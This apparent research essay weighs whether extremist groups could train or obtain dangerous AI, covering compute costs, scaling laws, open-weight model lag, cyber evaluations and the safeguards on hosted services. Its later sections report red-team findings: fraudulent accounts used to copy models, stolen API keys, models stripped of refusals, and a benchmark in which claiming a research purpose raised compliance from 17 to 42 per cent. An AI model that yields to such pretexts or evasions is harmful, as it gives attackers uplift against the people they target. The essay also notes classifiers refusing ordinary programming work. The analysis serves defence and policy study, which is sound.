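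Skilled staff may be harder to get than chips. A training run on thousands of chips breaks down often, and someone has to work out whether the cause is a faulty part, a mistake in the code or bad data. People who can do this are scarce and earn very high salaries in lawful jobs. Islamic State did recruit engineers for its drones, but a few people can build a drone, crash it and try again cheaply. AI may ease the shortage. Bengio and colleagues report that developers now routinely use AI tools to write training code and generate training data. An extremist group could use a downloaded model for the same work, though it would still need people who could tell when the model was wrong.

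The Japanese religious movement Aum Shinrikyo is a useful precedent, because it had money and trained scientists and still fell far short of its aims. Aum released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing 13 people, but its leader, Shoko Asahara, wanted to kill vastly more. The movement had thousands of followers, a network of businesses and members with postgraduate training in chemistry and biology. In 1995, US Senate investigators put its assets at more than $1 billion, though that figure may be much too high.

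*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011), a study for the Center for a New American Security, draws on interviews with imprisoned members of the movement. It concludes that Aum's biological programme failed. The chemical programme made sarin, but the factory Aum built to produce it by the tonne never worked as planned. The study attributes these problems partly to a lack of tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people acquire by practice and cannot easily write down. Aum's scientists had degrees but little experience of the particular work, and the movement's secrecy cut them off from people who had that experience.

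Training a model also depends on practical skill, so a group of bright graduates could fail in the same way. But the AI project would be easier in some respects, because developers publish a good deal of working code that a group can copy exactly, and a failed training run does not poison anyone. Danzig and colleagues also judged Aum's chemical programme to be more capable than the Tokyo attack suggested. Aum did manage to use a weapon that chemists had discovered in the 1930s. Its record gives much more reason to doubt that such groups can carry out ambitious technical projects than to doubt that they can use older, proven technology.

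Aum also had a freedom that few extremist groups have. It was a registered religious organisation in a peaceful country, so it could own land, run companies and import equipment, and the police were reluctant to investigate it. After it killed people with sarin in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994, the police took nine months to raid its premises.

A frontier project and a DeepSeek-sized project differ most in how easily they can be kept secret. Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that governments can supervise frontier training because it depends on "huge, visible, expensive infrastructure" and because many steps in the chip supply chain involve only one to three companies worldwide. He adds that this would be less true if training became much more efficient or developers could spread it over many sites. Bengio and colleagues report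 progress on both and say many projects now depend less on large central facilities.

A site drawing 3.5 megawatts uses far less power than a gigawatt data centre and no more than many factories, so it might pass for a factory in an industrial district. In territory held by Islamic State it would have been very conspicuous. Diesel generators for the cluster would burn something like 17,000 litres of fuel a day, delivered by road for months, and all that power would leave the building as heat, with hostile aircraft overhead. LeCun's condition that nobody should detect the chips is therefore stricter than it may seem, because it rules out the places where an extremist group is strongest.

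The first obstacle depends on the group. A small cell would run out of money first, and so would Islamic State's present leadership. Islamic State in 2014 had the money for a model like V3 but nowhere safe to put the machines. A rich, legal organisation like Aum could probably buy and hide the chips, and a lack of experienced staff would be the most likely reason for it to fail. None of these groups could afford to train a frontier model. A sympathetic government could provide everything they lack, but it would have little reason to train a model for them when it could give them a copy of one it already had.

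## Do resources or ideas decide who wins an AI race?

An extremist group cannot pay for a frontier training run at today's prices, but those prices depend on today's methods. If someone found a much better way to train models, a small team might do for a few million dollars what now costs hundreds of millions. Anyone who expects extremist groups always to lose an AI race therefore has to argue that money matters more than ideas. The argument goes like this:

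1. A model's performance rises predictably with the compute its developer uses to train it.
2. Good methods soon become widely known, so no developer can rely on better ideas to stay ahead.
3. The richest developers can buy the most compute, so they will have the best models, and a poor group cannot overtake them.
4. An extremist group's AI will therefore never be a serious danger.

Recent research supports much of this argument's account of who will have the best models. Its last step, which infers that groups with worse models pose little danger, is weak.

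### What more compute buys

Developers can use formulas called scaling laws to predict fairly well how much a model will improve if they train it with more compute. Most of these formulas predict the model's loss, a measure of how badly it guesses the next token in a text. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites a 2020 study in which loss fell smoothly as compute, data and model size grew, over a millionfold range.

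Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use this version:

L = 1070 ÷ C^0.155 + 1.7

L is the loss and C is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run. More compute cannot bring the loss below 1.7, because human writing is partly unpredictable.

| Operations in training | Loss | Amount above the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 1.99 | 0.29 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.90 | 0.20 |
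| 10²⁵ | 1.84 | 0.14 |
| 10²⁶ | 1.80 | 0.10 |

Every tenfold increase in compute removes about 30 per cent of the loss that remains above the floor, so more compute brings predictable but shrinking improvements. Going from 10²³ to 10²⁴ operations lowers the loss by 0.09, while going from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ takes a hundred times as many extra operations and lowers it by only 0.04.

A small fall in loss can matter a lot. For example, few words in ordinary text depend on arithmetic, but a model has to learn the rules of arithmetic to predict those words.

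In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton drew a broader conclusion from 70 years of AI research: "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Researchers had repeatedly tried to build their own understanding of a problem into their programs. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, simpler programs that could use more computing power eventually did better. Sutton thought the lesson was bitter because researchers find it more satisfying to succeed through their own insight.

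Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" supports only part of the argument that resources decide who wins. It compares kinds of AI methods, and a general method that makes good use of computation is itself an idea. Sutton also attributes the success of such methods to the falling price of computation, which helps poor developers as well as rich ones.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) tests this more directly. It analyses the scores of 809 models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam in many subjects. It uses regression to separate the effect of training compute from the effects of release date, developer and individual model. Compute accounted for 77 per cent of the best model's performance at the start of the period and 88 per cent at the end. The compute behind the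 top model grew by a factor of nearly 5,000 over the period, while methods shared across the industry made training only 7.5 times as efficient.

Below the frontier, methods mattered much more. Across all 809 models, compute explained only 32 per cent of the differences in scores. The compute needed to reach a modest score fell by a factor of 50 among the major developers, and by a factor of about 8,000 when small developers are included. Microsoft also got about 60 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, and DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much. Some of this advantage may come from other developers' spending, since the researchers count distillation as one of a developer's techniques.

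The figures for secretive companies' models rely on outside estimates of their size, but Mertens and colleagues found the same pattern when they left those models out. Their study did not cover reasoning models, which have become much more important since. Within these limits, the results support the claim that money decides who has the best model, and suggest that ideas are the main factor in how cheaply everyone else can get a fairly good one.

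### The case for ideas

Better methods and data have made training much more efficient, though nobody knows exactly how much. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay by Anson Ho for Epoch AI, collects the main estimates. Some researchers compare how much compute it took to train models from different years that perform equally well. Others fit a statistical model to many releases at once. Their central estimates mostly imply that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of 3 to 16 each year. The margins of error run from almost no progress to a factor of about 300.

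Ho's own best guess is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. One of his examples needs fewer assumptions and implies a gain of 2 to 5 times a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3, released in 2020, but does substantially better on a general-knowledge exam.

Small teams can also discover important methods with little equipment. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. One was the transformer, the network design behind almost all current language models. Its inventors trained every model in their 2017 paper on a single machine with eight chips.

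Barnett looked at 36 innovations and estimated the compute behind each from the experiments in its original paper. Someone with no more than eight H100 chips could have developed about half of them. Nine took a negligible number of operations, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation, although some of those nine needed many chips for a short test.

On this evidence, a lack of chips alone would not stop a small group from having a good idea. But Barnett counted only the experiments that researchers published, which leaves out failed attempts and many later tests on larger models. The number of operations used in such experiments has also been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continue, a typical innovation in 2028 will come from a team with about 1,000 H100s, half as many chips as DeepSeek used to train V3.

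Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, expects ideas to become more important again. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and said another age of research would begin in 2026. He has still found it useful to have a lot of money. His company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised $3 billion by the time of the interview, more than the highest estimate of Islamic State's income in its best year.

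### Do better methods need more compute?

Someone who discovers a method on eight chips may still need thousands to benefit from it. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) distinguish innovations that help models of every size from those that help mainly large ones. They tested examples of both by training small language models at two sizes. The innovations that should help at any size made training up to 3.5 times as efficient. Those that depend on scale made the smaller models worse and had little net effect on the larger ones.

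Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to work out how much of the past decade's progress depended on scale. They trained small transformers with and without particular improvements, and compared them with an LSTM, the type of network most language researchers used before the transformer. At the smallest scale, everything they tested added up to a 7.9-fold gain, but the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with more compute.

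When the researchers extended these trends to the compute developers used in 2023, the total gain since 2012 was a factor of 3,360. Switching to the transformer accounted for a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and training data for another 3.7. Together these two changes made up 88 per cent of the gain on a logarithmic scale, which is used because the factors multiply. Both changes help large developers more than small ones. For someone limited to 10¹⁶ operations, methods may have improved by a factor of only 20 over the decade, less than the factor of 32 the researchers expect from better hardware.

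This is good evidence that a rich developer gains more from the same idea, but the size of the difference is very uncertain. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ operations, so the researchers had to extend their trend by a factor of about 100,000 to reach 2023 levels. The researchers also did no experiments on training data, which may be the source of much of the progress.

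*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, which Patel and Han published in September 2026, fills part of that gap. They took a publicly documented training recipe and a public text collection for each of several years between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on different combinations using up to 10¹⁹ operations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, while better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, they improved efficiency by a factor of 1.57 a year, about half the best-known estimate of 3.

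Better data could help a poor group more than a new network design would, because anyone can download the public datasets and small models benefit most from careful selection. Large models have room to learn from lower-quality text as well. But Patel and Han stress that their measure undervalues work on models, because much of that work keeps enormous training runs from breaking down and shows little benefit in a small experiment. Data is also expensive at the frontier, where OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on it, according to Epoch AI.

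It is less clear whether clever researchers can make up for a shortage of compute when searching for new methods. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) looks at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and compute between 2014 and 2024, as compute became cheaper relative to salaries. If a company can easily substitute one for the other, it should shift strongly toward whichever becomes relatively cheaper.

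They measured this with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero if extra staff are useless without extra compute and above one if each can readily replace the other. Their simplest model gave 2.58, which would mean a talented team could get by with few chips. When they allowed for the possibility that useful experiments must grow with frontier models, the estimate fell to about zero. They had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute. Their results are compatible with almost any view of how well talent can replace compute.

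Companies' spending on research compute shows that they treat experiments as essential, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that a shortage of compute for experiments could hold back new methods. AI may strengthen the link between money and ideas, because if AI systems take over much of the research, the number of "researchers" a developer has will depend on how much compute it can spare to run them.

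A poor group would be unlikely to overtake the leaders through a new method, because it would have to discover something that thousands of better-equipped people had missed. Once the method became known, richer developers could use it on far more chips and would probably gain more from it. The group's best chance would be to keep the discovery secret, but it would still have to pay for a training run large enough to benefit from the method.

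### Talent, secrecy and the leader's margin

In May 2023 the newsletter SemiAnalysis published a leaked internal Google memo titled "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI". In business, a moat is something that protects a company from its competitors. In Woodward and Rogoyski's summary, there was no fundamental reason why one AI laboratory could not overtake another.

The memo fits the claim that good methods spread, but it counts against the view that the richest developers have a secure lead. If no laboratory has a lasting advantage, developers have to spend heavily on each new model to regain the lead. Judging by Mertens and colleagues' figures, this is roughly what happened. They also found that some companies had efficient methods of their own, and concluded that techniques may spread more slowly than people often assume. But these methods helped much more with small, cheap models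 than with the best ones.

In 2017, the leading AI companies regularly published their research, and staff and interns carried ideas with them when they changed jobs. That year, the philosopher Nick Bostrom reasoned in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that if everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in compute and data. More developers would then be close to the state of the art, and the leader's margin would be narrower.

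The smaller a developer's lead, the less time it has for precautions before a competitor catches up. Bostrom imagines a developer that needs six more months to make a finished system safe. If its nearest competitor is three months behind, the developer can do that work only by giving up its lead. The same reasoning applies to a company that wants to hold back a dangerous model while others prepare their defences.

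Bostrom thought openness in AI development could help or hurt small groups. It makes compute more important, and richer groups can buy more of it. But it also means small groups don't have to discover everything themselves. If all development were secret, each group would have to make every necessary discovery on its own, so a large organisation's chance of winning would be more than proportionate to its size. If everyone shared their work and only one idea was missing, each group's chance would be roughly proportionate to its size.

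An extremist group would still have a poor chance. If 10,000 equally able people were looking for the missing idea, a team of 20 would have about a 1 in 500 chance of finding it first. Bostrom's scenario also assumes that enough computing power is already available to use the idea as soon as someone finds it. The evidence on scale suggests that a developer would first need to acquire a lot of computing power, at least for methods like the transformer.

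So the resources argument is probably right that an extremist group will not lead. But the argument assumes that methods spread, which also makes it cheaper for the group to reach a level that the leaders have already passed. *GATE* (2025), which sets out an economic model of AI automation, makes the similar point that better algorithms may reduce the cost of existing abilities faster than they create new ones.

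### Being first and being good enough

A group that wants to hurt people does not have to win the race, because it needs only a model good enough for its purpose. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with chess in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*. The strongest programs may keep improving as long as people give them more compute. But a cheap smartphone can already beat a world champion, even though it would lose to the best chess program.

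Fogelson and colleagues prove that the gap between a rich developer and a poor one eventually shrinks to nothing on any measure of ability that has a maximum, such as the percentage of attempts at a task that succeed. The proof assumes that better hardware and methods keep helping both developers. It holds even if the rich developer's spending grows exponentially and the poor one's stays the same, because both are approaching the same maximum. On measures with no maximum, such as the length of the longest task a model can complete, the rich developer can stay ahead forever.

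Their simplified account of errors shows how little a lead can matter on a particular task. They assume that a model succeeds only if it gets every step right, and calculate that halving its errors takes about 90 times as much training compute. A developer using the same methods with a ninetieth of the leader's compute would then have the square of the leader's success rate.

| Leader's success rate | Success rate with a ninetieth of the compute |
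|---|---|
| 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 95% | 90% |
| 99% | 98% |

The poorer developer has almost no chance on a task that the best model can barely do, but when the best model does a task reliably, the difference between the two models is too small to protect anyone. Real tasks are less clear-cut because a person can correct a model's mistakes or ask it to try again, which would help the weaker model too.

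How long a poor developer takes to catch up depends on assumptions that are hard to check. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach and colleagues compare a developer that always spends $1,000 with one whose spending multiplies by about 3.6 each year. Under their assumed rates of progress in hardware and methods, the gap in loss is widest after a little over three years and then narrows. They assumed that new methods help small and large models equally, but some of the same researchers later found reason to doubt this. Fogelson and colleagues reply that the poor developer would still eventually catch up on any measure with a maximum, even if it took longer. But their theorem doesn't show when, and a long enough delay could greatly affect people's safety.

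Being ahead does protect people when an attacker has to beat a defender. Fogelson and colleagues say that the number of targets someone can attack, the speed of an attack and the ability to adapt to active defences may have no useful maximum, or may depend on which side is better. If a bank uses AI to look for intruders, a group with a weaker model may fail to break in, even if its model would have seemed very good a few years earlier. But Fogelson and colleagues think some other dangers depend mainly on whether a model passes a fixed threshold, such as being able to automate a phishing campaign or guide a novice through the key steps of making a weapon.

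Many of the harms extremist groups cause do not involve a contest between two AI systems. Most of the people Boko Haram attacked had no AI that could stop a bullet or a bomb, and governments' better chemists did not protect Aum Shinrikyo's victims on the Tokyo subway.

The first three claims in the resources argument can therefore be true while the conclusion is false. Suppose companies always have the best models and an extremist group's models are always three years behind. If the companies' models can reliably guide a novice through a deadly attack in 2030, the group's models can do the same in 2033. To show that people would be safe, the argument also needs the premise that defenders will use those three years, and their better models, to make that attack fail.

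## How soon does a leading capability become cheap enough for anyone?

Some developers give away the weights of models they train, and the best of those models are only months behind the leaders. If an extremist group instead had to train its own models and wait for prices to fall, its models might well be three years behind the best.

### How fast training gets cheaper

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how an ability can spread to poorer developers while the richest stay ahead. They describe a model's performance with a short formula:

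p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money a developer invests in compute, f_h converts that money into a number of operations, and f_a converts operations into performance p. Cheaper chips improve f_h, and better methods improve f_a.

The investment needed to reach a given level of performance falls over time, so more developers can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. They also describe a performance effect, in which the same investment buys better performance over time. The richest developers benefit from the performance effect too, so they usually discover new abilities first, including dangerous ones.

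Suppose that training a model with a particular ability costs $100 million today, and that the price falls threefold every year. The wait until it costs $1 million is:

log(100) ÷ log(3) = 4.2 years

A developer with $10 million could afford the ability after about two years. A developer with $1 million, which even Islamic State's depleted central leadership could find, would have to wait longer. By then, the first company's $100 million would buy what would have cost $10 billion at the start, so that company might still be far ahead. Leading companies also raise their budgets, which extends their lead but does not slow the fall in the price of older abilities.

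A threefold fall is close to the pre-2023 rates that Pilz and colleagues collected. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price. Pilz and colleagues also report that chip performance per dollar doubled about every two years. More recent rates can be estimated by combining that figure with the estimates of algorithmic progress by Patel and Han and by Anson Ho.

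| Evidence | Annual fall in cost | Wait from $100 million to $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, 2017–2021 | 3.8-fold | 3.5 years |
| Matching GPT-3, 2020–2022 | 3.2-fold | 4.0 years |
| Chip trend with Patel and Han's estimate | 2.2-fold | 5.8 years |
| Chip trend with Ho's best guess | 14-fold | 1.7 years |

The last two rows differ so much because nobody knows how fast methods are improving. All four waits also leave out the experiments that come before a final run. Denain and Wu's figures imply that the whole project needs 4 to 10 times as much compute as the final run. If the price falls threefold a year, that would add between one and two years to each wait.

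### How far behind the free models are

Pilz and colleagues first assume that developers can use only models they have trained themselves. They then drop that assumption, because once a company publishes a model's weights, everyone else can pay only to run the model, not to train it. The wait for an ability then depends on the capability lag, which is the time until someone publishes a model with that ability.

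*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model, one with private weights, first scored as well. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was still the best open-weight model and was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The lag was similar in earlier years: Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025.

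Other general estimates are slightly longer. Epoch AI found that the lag averaged four months in the period from January to May 2026, compared with three months from January 2023 to October 2025. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives about 4.4 months, using data from the research organisation METR on the length of tasks that models can complete.

Open-weight models have tended to be further behind in cybersecurity. In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated a lag of 6 to 7 months by comparing GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with earlier closed models on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability.

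*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the wait was about five months. The authors' employer, Anthropic, announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 as the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish without human help. Anthropic gave it only to selected defenders at first, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had anything similar. By September, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which also had strong abilities of this kind. Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and has an interest in stressing the model's danger, but Barry, who measured it independently, also found it to be the strongest open-weight model for cyber work.

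### Why the estimates differ

Part of the difference comes from the rule for deciding when one model has caught up with another. Because scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculates them many times from random samples of the test results. It counts an open-weight model as level with an older closed one if the open-weight model scores higher in at least 5 per cent of those recalculations. This generous rule gives an average lag of four months, which grows to six when Epoch AI instead requires the open-weight model to have the higher score.

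The size of the gap also depends on when it is measured. It is narrowest on the day a strong open-weight model comes out, and it grows until someone publishes a better one. Raschka's 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro is the gap on the model's release day, while Epoch AI's four months is an average over every day in the period.

The delay also depends on the kind of task. On short tests of particular cyber skills, AISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On simulated attacks that take many steps, it only matched a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI has fewer of these long tests and treats their results as weaker evidence.

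Comparisons over several years are even harder because the tests change. SemiAnalysis judged that open-weight models did not catch up with GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in early 2023, until Llama 3.1 405B came out in July 2024. But on the index Raschka uses, the same Llama model was 71 days behind the frontier.

Most of these figures probably understate the lag. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. Companies also have stronger, unreleased models. A defender with early access to one may have several more months of warning than public scores suggest.

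### Kimi K3

A single figure for the lag can mislead, as Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, shows. Moonshot opened it to customers on 16 July 2026 and released the weights later that month. The technology news site TechInformed reports that it has 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. Raschka puts it 95 days behind the frontier at release. Nathan Lambert, in his newsletter Interconnects, called it the strongest open model yet and noted that it ranked second on one general index and third on another.

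Kimi K3 was much weaker at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint evaluation by the UK's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). One test gave models 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code and measured how far they got towards exploiting each one. K3 scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, while the leading closed models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

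The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, K3 reached step 17, and the best American models reached step 28.5. But K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two most reliable closed models.

The simulated network was easier to attack than a real one because nobody was defending it, the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers had built in a route for the attacker. UK AISI and CAISI concluded only that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. Moonshot's hosting of the model also limited which tests they could run, so they based their overall rating of K3's cyber ability on the Chrome test alone. Irregular's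 *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports broadly consistent results. K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2, but it produced no verified solutions on Irregular's harder set of problems.

For a hostile user, K3 may have been closer to the closed models than these scores suggest. The evaluators switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards to measure their full capabilities, but an ordinary customer would face those safeguards. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

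Moonshot's models soon overcame K3's weakness. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released in November, did about as well as a closed model from June on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Neither model completed the hardest network. AISI concluded that open-weight models had become more capable but still lagged closed models by roughly as much as before.

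### What distillation contributes

Distillation helps followers catch up with less work. The developer of a leading reasoning model has to collect hard problems, find ways to check solutions and run many attempts until the model learns what works. A follower can instead send similar problems to the finished model and train on its answers. This can save months of post-training, but the follower still needs a good model to start from.

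The Decoder, a technology news site, suggested that distillation might explain why K3 was so much weaker at cyberattacks than in general. If K3 learned from closed models that refuse to help with attacks, it would have seen few good examples. But Lambert attributes K3's success to Moonshot's work on data, algorithms and other familiar parts of training. Public evidence does not show how much distillation and Moonshot's own work each contributed, so it is unclear how much longer the lag would be without distillation.

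Distillation also moves abilities from large open-weight models to small ones. In January 2025, DeepSeek published R1 along with much smaller models that it had trained on R1's answers, one with only 1.5 billion parameters. No company can stop this kind of distillation by closing an account, because the stronger model is already public.

### What it takes to run one

Running a free model still takes hardware. If each of K3's 2.8 trillion parameters takes up four bits, a common compressed format, the weights fill about 1.4 terabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need 18 chips. Three servers with eight chips each would hold the weights and leave room for the model's working memory.

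At the prices used earlier for DeepSeek's cluster, three such servers would cost $1.2 million to $1.5 million. Renting them at $2 per chip per hour would cost $48 an hour, or about $1,150 a day. They would draw at most about 31 kilowatts, not counting cooling, and a diesel generator can supply that much. Without compression, at 16 bits per parameter, the group would need nine servers. A group with territory and a few million dollars could therefore own the hardware, while a small cell would probably have to rent it.

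Most users would find it simpler to pay a company that already runs the model. AISI compared the cost of a long simulated attack that used 100 million tokens. At the developers' advertised prices, it was about $85 with either of two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro was also less capable. A company that sells access has a chance to notice what the customer is doing.

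Smaller models avoid that risk. Google's Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from April 2026, has about 31 billion parameters. In the same four-bit format it takes up about 16 gigabytes, so it fits on a good gaming graphics card. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an August 2025 finding that models small enough for such cards match frontier performance within a year or less. That finding is more than a year old, and small models usually store fewer facts than large ones with similar test scores. Still, a year is much shorter than the four years in the worked example, and the user pays for a gaming computer instead of a $1 million training run.

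### Islamic State's drones

Islamic State acquired drones in a similar way. The United States first fired missiles from Predator drones in 2001, after years of expensive development. Islamic State never built anything comparable, but it bought small drones made for hobbyists and photographers and adapted them in its workshops to carry explosives. In October 2016, one of its drones exploded, killing two Kurdish fighters in northern Iraq. During the battle of Mosul, the group regularly used drones to drop small munitions on Iraqi troops.

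Commercial manufacturers had done the difficult work of making a cheap aircraft that almost anyone could fly, so the group's engineers only had to add what those manufacturers did not sell. American drones remained far better, but the cheap ones could still harm the soldiers beneath them.

About 15 years passed between the first Predator strikes and Islamic State's first deadly drone attacks, while open-weight models now follow closed ones within months. The group also had to buy each drone, smuggle it into a war zone and replace it when someone shot it down, whereas it can copy a model's weights as often as it likes. But a model that gives advice, unlike an armed drone, can kill only if people with the materials and skill act on that advice.

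## Can extremists be kept out of AI services run by companies?

Contacts abroad helped Boko Haram's factions set up the ordinary accounts they used with AI companies. A company can stop such customers only if it notices something wrong with them or their requests, but an extremist often looks like any other user.

### Checks on who opens an account

Most services ask for an email address or phone number, and for a payment card if the customer wants a subscription. These details help a company spot one person opening hundreds of accounts, but they reveal little about that person. Some companies now ask for more. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the company asks some users for a physical government photo ID and may also ask for a live selfie. An outside firm, Persona, does the checks.

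Identity checks can detect a borrowed passport or a banned customer who returns under the same name, but they cannot show what a customer believes or who else will read the AI's answers. Boko Haram's specialist units, for example, passed answers on to fighters.

Some misuse also comes through the accounts of honest customers, who would pass any check at sign-up. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole a company's API key, a code that lets software use the model, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

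Companies also refuse to serve whole countries, but these blocks depend on where a customer appears to be, and a determined organisation can get around them. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, yet The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that the company accused seven China-based laboratories of copying its models' abilities. Anthropic said one of them, Moonshot, had sent almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Few extremist groups could organise fraud on that scale, but a group would need only a handful of accounts.

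Blocking a whole region is also a crude way to stop a small group. A block on Nigeria would cut off more than 200 million people, almost none of whom have any connection to Boko Haram, and it would not stop a supporter in Europe from using the service and passing on the answers.

### Refusals and filters

Once someone has an account, guardrails can still stop harmful requests. Many companies filter questions and answers with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems. Guardrails work best when the request itself is clearly harmful, such as a request for bomb-making instructions.

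Many requests that would help extremists are not clearly harmful. A farmer, a delivery rider and a fighter could all ask how to get more range from a motorcycle, and the correct answer would be the same for all three. Translating a speech or planning a journey can also serve an attack. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) sets out a compromise for questions about violence, under which ChatGPT should discuss the subject for historical, educational or preventive reasons but leave out detailed instructions.

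A company can also block more than it needs to. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes classifiers for cyberattacks that block ambiguous requests and some that are probably harmless. This "safety margin" makes harmful requests less likely to get through, but programmers doing ordinary work sometimes get refusals. The approach is practical for a fairly narrow subject like hacking, but doing the same for translation or vehicle repair would make a company's product useless to most customers.

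### The Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark

In July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism published the first benchmark specifically for measuring how AI models respond to terrorist requests. It tested 27 models with almost 2,500 prompts based on real terrorist uses. The models fully refused 57 per cent of the time. In another 15 per cent of responses, they began with a refusal or warning but then supplied the content.

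Of all responses, 43 per cent were not full refusals, but about a third gave usable uplift, because a model can agree to help without providing anything useful.

The models refused around 80 per cent of requests about explosives, but only around a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons or acquiring firearms. Tech Against Terrorism concludes that developers should extend refusal training beyond the most recognisable threats.

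Compliance also rose from 17 to 42 per cent when the testers asked for the same technical content but said it was for research rather than to cause harm. Some sensitivity to purpose is reasonable, since people who study terrorism need to ask about it. But a model usually cannot check the reason a user gives, so a safeguard that depends on it mainly stops people who admit that they intend harm.

These results are a poor guide to how well companies protect hosted services, because only four of the 27 models were closed and the rest were open-weight. Someone had removed the refusals from two of the open-weight models, which complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests. Anthropic's Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, so a model's training mattered more than whether its weights were public.

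The test was also a pilot. Tech Against Terrorism covered 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse it had identified, and asked each question once, only in English, with no follow-up. It regards its figures as a minimum because a real user can keep asking. That is fair for a model running on its own, but on a hosted service, someone who keeps asking about attacks also gives the company more chances to notice and close the account. The benchmark did not measure how often that happens.

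Investigators from CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ten consumer chatbots by posing as teenagers planning violence. Eight of the chatbots gave help. Even the more cautious services often failed to refuse. SOFX, a defence news site, reports that Claude refused in 68 per cent of its responses and Snapchat's My AI in 54 per cent.

### Monitoring and bans

A series of messages can reveal a plan that no single message would. OpenAI uses automated systems to look for such patterns within and across conversations, and trained staff review what the systems flag. If they find a serious breach of the rules, the company closes the account and tries to find any other accounts the person has. It tells the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to other people.

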